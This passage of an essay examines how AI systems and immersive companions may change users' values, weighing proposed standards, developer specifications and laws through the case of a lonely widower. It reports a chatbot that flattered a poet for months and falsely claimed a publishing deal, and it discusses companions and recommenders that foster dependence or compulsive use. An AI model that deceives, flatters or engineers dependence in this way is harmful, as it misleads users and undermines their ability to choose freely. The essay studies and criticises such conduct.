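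The numbers seem to leave out a relevant difference, since Bob comes to believe false things while Diana remembers how good exercise feels. A fuller description could include this, but a designer would then have to decide in advance which differences matter, across everything an AI might talk about with its users. It is also unclear whether Diana should get her nudge. If she scores it −100, she may have a good reason to want to be left alone that evening.

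A difference in factual belief wouldn't settle every case. Clara might believe nothing false about the convent before or after entering it, and her earlier and later selves would still disagree. Another woman with the same scores might be joining a community that isolated its members from their families.

### Limits instead of a single score

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept the dynamic-reward approach but think ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. They say inaction always satisfies the rule. That is true only of the rule's first part, as Taylor's case shows, but their practical worry is reasonable. In their view, AI systems can't avoid influencing people, so designers should limit that influence while still trying to improve people's lives.

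Their main limit is an influence budget. At each step, the designer estimates the distance between the person's expected outlook and the outlook they would have had under some baseline. If Δₜ is the distance at step *t*, *B* the total budget and δ the maximum distance at any step, the AI must satisfy:

Δ₀ + Δ₁ + … + Δₙ ≤ *B*, and Δₜ ≤ δ at every step

The baseline need not be inaction. For a teaching system, it could be the effect of a good human tutor, which would allow the AI to change a pupil about as much as that tutor would.

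The formula has some odd consequences. Suppose a listener comes to love music, which moves her one unit from the baseline, and she stays there. She exhausts a budget of 10 in ten steps, even though she changed only once. A brief obsession of the same size would use less of the budget than a lasting love. Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit how fast people change, but it limits how far they can be from the baseline, so someone could move the full distance in a single step. The formula also compares average outlooks, so an AI that was equally likely to push someone to either political extreme might leave the average unchanged and use none of the budget.

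Another of their limits requires the person to endorse what happened when they look back from the end. This has the same weakness as final reward, because Bob the conspiracy theorist would endorse his conversion. A separate limit, which forbids the AI to worsen factual errors that shape what people want, would protect him better. It would rule out Bob's conspiracy theories and allow Diana's nudges. Kanwal and Tran add that the AI should avoid setting people's short-term wants against their deeper values, and should keep people's options open when it is unsure what they want.

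Using several limits is more promising than relying on one score, because they can reflect facts that Bob's and Diana's numbers omit. But Kanwal and Tran don't test the limits or say how large the budget should be. They also concede that no intervention is an inadequate baseline when someone's existing preferences involve addiction, discrimination or violence. Leaving such preferences alone may not be good for the person.

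### When the AI offers the experience

Tomas entered an immersive world to climb mountains and ended up defending his rank in a guild. How an AI would treat that change depends on which reward it maximises. Under real-time reward, it would maximise his enjoyment from minute to minute, and could lead him to the guild if players there are easier to please. Under final reward, it would rely on a survey at the end of the year, in which he would give a score of 9 out of 10. Under initial reward, it would keep sending him back to the mountains, even if he had genuinely outgrown them.

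ParetoUD gives Tomas limited protection. By his original outlook, he would have rated life in the guild 3. Suppose he rated his life outside, where he is ill, 2 before joining and 1 afterward. If these are his only two possible outlooks, he prefers the guild to inaction under both, so the rule allows the AI to lead him there. A year of climbing might score 8 by his original outlook and 4 by his later one. The rule allows that policy too, and it doesn't rank the two. Inaction is an easy standard to beat when someone's present life is going badly, and people in that position may be the most likely to accept an immersive world.

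Inaction is also hard to define once Tomas is inside. Researchers have studied the influence of social media feeds by comparing them with chronological feeds, random recommendations, or no platform at all, and each comparison can give a different answer. In a world that an AI generates from moment to moment, even an empty landscape is something the AI has made. The designer could treat never having offered the world as inaction, but would then have to estimate what Tomas would have come to value during a year at home.

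Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose values are changing even though they have no theory of how to do it. They suggest that an AI might likewise aim for acceptable compromises rather than a perfect policy. If inaction is the only policy that every self could accept, designers should consider whether to build the system at all.

Their model also has no direct way to score a move from one outlook to another, because it scores only states and actions. This matters for anyone who wants to change. Giang, for example, sought out Gail's company to become less serious. The model could record this only as a high score for seeing Gail, the same score he would give if he simply enjoyed the company. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the model so that people can say which changes in themselves they would welcome. An AI could then treat the change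 Giang wants differently from an unwanted one that would leave him just as satisfied.

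## What rules should an AI follow when it offers such a change?

Martin is 58 and lives alone. His wife died three years ago, he works from home, and most weeks the only person he talks to for long is his sister. An AI assistant can offer him a lasting companion in an immersive world, someone to cook, walk and argue with every evening. The assistant correctly predicts that within a year he will prefer the companion to human company.

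Martin would like company tonight, but he dislikes the thought of no longer wanting people. On a scale from 0 to 10, he scores his present life 3 and life with the companion 2, because he counts the change in himself as a drawback. After the change, he would score life with the companion 9 and his old life 1.

Carroll and colleagues' eight objectives all use scores like these. Most other proposed standards instead set conditions on how an AI may behave.

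### How the change comes about

Nora Ammann judges a change in values by the process that produced it. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of essays, she argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones. She takes the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes a government's procedures rather than the merits of its policies.

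Her examples are three people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects that his friend hears something he is missing, so he spends weeks listening until he hears it too. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system starts showing Finley a stream of videos about it, and becomes obsessed within weeks. All three end up with the same harmless taste, so any objection to what happened to Elsa must concern how she acquired it.

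Ammann suggests that the legitimacy of a value change depends on how far people direct the change themselves and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel's change meets both conditions, Elsa's meets neither, and Finley's falls in between. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley never set out to like jazz. The recommender also served a company's interests and may have encouraged compulsive watching.

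Martin's case is closest to Finley's. If the assistant tells him its prediction, he will at least know how it expects him to change. But Daniel was trying to hear what his friend heard, whereas Martin wants comfort and would stop needing people as a side effect.

His ability to change course is harder to assess. He could take off the headset on any evening, but after a year he won't want to. A better test is how the companion would respond if he did want to. If he mentioned a neighbour's invitation, the companion might encourage him to go, or it might act hurt and become a little more charming. Designers could check this with simulated users, even if Martin never mentions a neighbour.

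Ammann presents her account as a starting point, and its second condition needs some flexibility. New parents can't stop or redirect the change, but many of them chose it freely.

Her warning about blocking legitimate change rests on the value of freedom. A society that kept people from pursuits that might change them would deny them a say in who they become. An AI could do this by accident, through what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls *value collapse*. People who measure something they value with a number tend to stop noticing what the number leaves out, as when students chase grades and lose their curiosity. An assistant that chose someone's hobbies to match their existing tastes would rarely show them anything that could change those tastes. An assistant that tried to protect Martin by increasing his weekly hours of human contact could make a similar mistake, because it would count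 a dull pub quiz but not a letter to an old friend.

### Approval before and after

Thaler and Sunstein's test is that a nudge should leave people better off as judged by themselves, which is easy to pass if the later Martin is the judge. In *Nudging for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew looks for a replacement that also takes account of the earlier self. Carroll and colleagues built on a strict version, which requires the person's approval both before and after the change. Martin now rates life with the companion below his present life, so under this version the assistant may not steer him towards it.

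Pettigrew also uses his weighted average of a person's selves, which is much more permissive here. Let *w* be the weight on the present Martin, and let the average include only the selves who exist in each outcome.

Accepting: 2*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 7*w*

Declining: 3

Accepting is better whenever *w* is below 6/7, or about 0.86. Clara's limit on this version was only 1/7, because she scored her present life 8 and Martin scores his 3. Under the average, an AI therefore has the most freedom to change people whose lives are going badly.

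The strict version has a different weakness, which is that a single point can change the result. On a worse evening Martin might score his present life 1, and the nudge would pass. An assistant that could choose when to ask him could therefore determine the result, so someone should ask him on several days.

Koralus (2025) argues in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* that AI makes nudging more dangerous because of its scale. A pension scheme that enrols employees by default influences one decision. An assistant that frames a person's choices all day could leave them living by what Koralus calls "autocomplete for life". Sunstein defends nudging partly by arguing that it is unavoidable, because choices are always presented in some way. Koralus replies that many old cities have layouts that nobody planned, and that calling this urban planning would be confusing. Similarly, any reply to "I'm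 lonely" will influence Martin a little, but the assistant doesn't have to make an offer that it knows will change what he wants.

Koralus proposes that AI systems ask questions that help people think for themselves, as Socrates did. The assistant could ask Martin which friendships he would like to have in five years. Asking him is better than giving a recommendation, though questions can also steer him. If the assistant asked only about what he might lose, it would be arguing against the offer without admitting it.

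### What he would endorse on reflection

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, proposed that a very powerful AI should follow humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, which is what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", to the extent that their wishes would then agree. Applied to Martin alone, this means the assistant should do what he would endorse after careful, well-informed thought. This differs from retrospective endorsement, because the later Martin may approve of the companion without having thought about it at all.

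The philosopher Joe Carlsmith objects in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021) that reflection may not lead to a single answer. People can reflect for different lengths of time, in different orders and in different company, and these routes may end in different values even if each looks like an improvement on what they think now. Carlsmith also imagines a vastly enhanced version of himself whose values seem alien to him. He would still have to decide for himself whether to trust it.

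Martin could spend a month talking to other widowers, alone with his books, or discussing the offer with the companion. The first might lead him to value friendship more, the second to be content with solitude, and the third to favour the companion, even if he knew the same facts each time. An assistant that chose how he spent the month would therefore partly choose his conclusion.

Reflection can still settle the easier cases. If Martin would reject the change after every reasonable way of reflecting on it, the assistant has a strong reason not to bring it about, and if he would accept it after all of them, there is little left to object to. Reflection doesn't settle the matter when different ways of reflecting lead to different conclusions, which is most likely when a choice changes a person's values.

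*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) treats endorsement on reflection as one safeguard among several. It argues that the more a system can influence what people prefer, the less their use of it is evidence that they benefit. Martin's nightly visits would show that the companion attracts him, which the assistant had already predicted. The paper therefore also calls for disclosure, reversibility, ways to contest what a system does, and independent measures of well-being. These measures could show that Martin was sleeping badly or neglecting his health. They couldn't determine how much he had lost by living without friends, because his earlier and later selves disagree about that.

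### The duties of a role

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences should not be the target of alignment. People construct their preferences from deeper reasons and values, they argue, and these preferences shift with time and context, so a general-purpose assistant can't simply be aligned with them. They propose that an AI should instead meet the standards appropriate to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in those standards should help negotiate them.

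Human professions already work somewhat like this. A therapist who made patients prefer therapy to their families would be failing in their duties, even if every patient was delighted. We could judge this without deciding whether the patients' old or new values were better. By the same reasoning, a good assistant might have to relieve Martin's loneliness in ways that left him able to manage without the assistant.

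The answer is less clear if the AI's role is to be a companion. Friends often change one another's values, and nobody has settled what an artificial friend owes a human one. The people with a stake would include Martin, people who already love their AI companions, and relatives such as Martin's sister, who could reasonably have a say in the general rule without being able to veto how he spends his evenings.

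Those people might not agree. A housebound person with no realistic prospect of making friends could reasonably reject a ban on lasting companions, while the parents of a lonely teenager could reasonably reject having no restrictions. Tan and colleagues favour many AI systems with different standards over one system that serves everybody's combined preferences. That would allow different rules for the housebound person and the teenager, but somebody must then decide which rules apply to Martin.

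### Keeping the ability to choose

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) begins with a security guard in Guangdong who worked twelve-hour shifts and wrote poems in his spare time. A chatbot praised his work for months. It then claimed to be negotiating a publishing contract worth 100,000 yuan, with a 30 percent share of royalties, and told him where in his town to meet an agent. When nobody came, he printed more than 500 pages of the conversations and took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation.

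Ji argues that the chatbot harmed the man by changing what future he thought he could have, as well as by giving him false information. The paper adapts Ullmann-Margalit's term "opting" to name a wider problem, the *illusion of opting*, in which people seem to make a large decision about their lives but only select an option that a system has arranged for them. Offering more options doesn't solve this if the system has also influenced which ones seem realistic or worth wanting.

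AI systems should therefore protect what Ji calls *meta-capacity*, the ability to form, test, revise and contest possible futures. People develop this ability with others' help, through role models, trusted advice and chances to experiment. Martin has few people left to advise him, and the companion would gradually replace them. After a year, he might ask only the companion whether the arrangement was good for him.

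Ji makes three demands. *Existential honesty* requires a system to admit the limits of its predictions. The assistant correctly predicts what Martin will prefer, but it shouldn't present that prediction as proof that he will be better off. *Ecological rationality* requires guidance to suit people's circumstances. Someone with a dozen friends could try the companion at little risk, while Martin could lose the only close relationship he has. *Counterfactual reparation* requires institutions to keep alternatives open and to help people whose path goes wrong. The company might have to record its predictions and help Martin rebuild a social life if he left.

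The third demand is the most original and would be the hardest to enforce, because Martin probably won't complain. Ji's argument also needs a way to tell a real decision from an illusory one, since families and schools also influence which futures seem possible. Ji accepts that outside influence is unavoidable, but thinks the danger is that AI speeds it up and closes it off, so that a future seems settled before the person has tested it. Ji doesn't measure this effect, but the paper supports the practical rule that an AI should slow such decisions down.

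### What developers have promised

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, bars the assistant from any relationship that "undermines the user's capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". This rule fits Martin's case closely because the assistant predicts that his desire for human company will weaken. OpenAI gives the rule its highest level of authority, so neither users nor outside developers can override it. On a natural reading, the assistant couldn't provide the companion even if Martin understood everything and asked for it.

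OpenAI added this rule in October 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The entries for December 2025 and August 2026 describe new guidance about teenagers and mention no change to the rule for adults.

The rule protects the present Martin's wish for company against the later Martin's indifference. It would also cover someone who had lost interest in people long before using AI, because the assistant must support all users' connection to the wider world. The rule therefore relies on a view about what is good for people as well as on what they wanted first.

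OpenAI also forbids its models to pursue revenue as a goal. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes this as a commitment to optimise for the user's benefit and not for "non-beneficial time-on-site". It doesn't settle who decides what is beneficial, and the later Martin would say that every hour benefited him. An independent check would help, and OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* announced that the company would include emotional reliance in its standard testing of future models. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec.

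*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out Anthropic's intentions for its assistant Claude, generally favours good judgement over fixed rules. It asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and to give weight to users' long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. Whether someone's reliance on Claude is acceptable depends largely on whether they would endorse it on reflection. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return because it adds something to their lives and not out of compulsion. It may give emotional support while caring that the person has other sources of it.

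This standard refers mainly to a Martin who has thought carefully, and who may be neither the present Martin nor the later one. It is therefore open to the objection that careful thought can lead to more than one answer. Carlsmith, one of the document's lead authors, raised this objection.

The constitution also offers a warning sign of manipulation: Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was influencing them, or would expect them to be upset if they found out. Martin would be upset now to discover that a companion was making him need people less, but once he had changed he probably wouldn't mind. The test therefore works for a change of values only if Claude imagines telling him at the start.

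Under the constitution, Claude could in principle help a housebound person find a lasting companion and advise Martin against one. OpenAI's rule would apply to both in the same way. Askell and colleagues concede that relying on judgement makes a system's behaviour less predictable and harder to evaluate. This is a serious disadvantage when millions of people may be having similar conversations in private.

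### What the law requires

Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only when the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The Act also bans systems that distort behaviour in harmful ways by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

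An honest offer to Martin would probably be legal, since he would know what the assistant predicted. A company that hid the prediction would be at greater legal risk. Even then, regulators would have to show significant harm to a man who says his life has improved from a 3 to a 9. Whether loneliness counts as a vulnerability is also uncertain, because the Act doesn't name it.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours that the companion isn't human and that they should take a break. An earlier draft would have restricted unpredictable rewards designed to keep people coming back, but legislators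 removed that part. New York requires reminders during long conversations for adults as well as minors.

These laws address deception and immediate danger. Martin knows that the companion is artificial, and he isn't suicidal. He would learn nothing new from a message every three hours while he gradually stopped wanting to see anyone else.

### Where the standards agree

The proposals largely support four safeguards, but most leave the details open. None of these safeguards requires anyone to decide which version of Martin has the better values.

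Besides disclosing that the companion is an AI, the assistant should tell Martin that he will probably come to prefer it to people, since this is the fact most likely to change his decision. It should say so plainly before he meets the companion, without adding that most users are glad afterwards.

A trial should end well before the predicted change is complete. Martin might spend two months with the companion and then a month without it before deciding. Without the break, he might accept just to relieve separation distress, which Kirk and colleagues measured. A slow start would also give him more time to notice what was happening, in line with Kanwal and Tran's concern about rapid change.

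Martin should be able to leave without losing money or the record of what he and the companion have done together, and the companion shouldn't plead with him to stay. The option to leave won't help him much if he never thinks about it, so he could also arrange in advance for his sister to visit every few months and ask how he is.

The last safeguard is that nobody should profit from the change. A company that charged by the hour would earn more as Martin's friendships lapsed. A flat fee would reduce this incentive without removing it, because the company would still lose money if he left. It would help if the company selling the companion did not also own the assistant advising Martin. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* makes the related argument that the same technology can be good or bad for people depending on who owns it and on what terms others can use it.

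### If he still says yes

Suppose Martin hears the prediction, completes the trial, spends his month without the companion, and accepts. OpenAI's rule would still forbid the offer. Pettigrew's strict test would allow it only if Martin now rated life with the companion above his present life. The change would be fairly legitimate on Ammann's account, because Martin directed much of the process and had real chances to stop. It would meet Ji's demands if Martin could still go back.

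The case for letting Martin choose is strong. He knows what his evenings are like, and the people who wrote the rules don't. Hermits and some nuns give up most human company, and other adults don't stop them. Refusing him the companion wouldn't give him friends, so he might spend the next twenty years living a life he scores 3. At least one of Lee and colleagues' interviewees found an AI relationship healing. If Akhlaghi's right to revelatory autonomy exists, Martin doesn't lose it by being lonely. A rule that no user can override also applies the same decision to hundreds of millions of people with very different lives.

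One reply is that a company doesn't interfere with Martin by declining to sell him something. That is true of a single company, but if every developer adopted the same rule, he couldn't buy it anywhere, and the effect on him would be much the same as a ban.

A better reply is that the change depends on how someone designed the companion, as Kirk and colleagues' comparison of warmer and colder versions suggests. A designer who can predict that Martin will lose interest in people can probably also build a companion that is sometimes unavailable, asks about his sister, and responds warmly when he has other plans. If this version would relieve his loneliness nearly as well, the company should offer it first. Martin's agreement to the other version wouldn't fully justify building it, because he could choose only from what the company had decided to make.

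He might still want the other version because of the change. He could say that he has spent three years missing people who don't call and would like to stop minding. If grief or depression explains the wish, he should have the chance to get treatment before anyone acts on it. If he has had that chance and still wants the change a year later, he is choosing it deliberately, and it is hard to say whom a refusal would protect.
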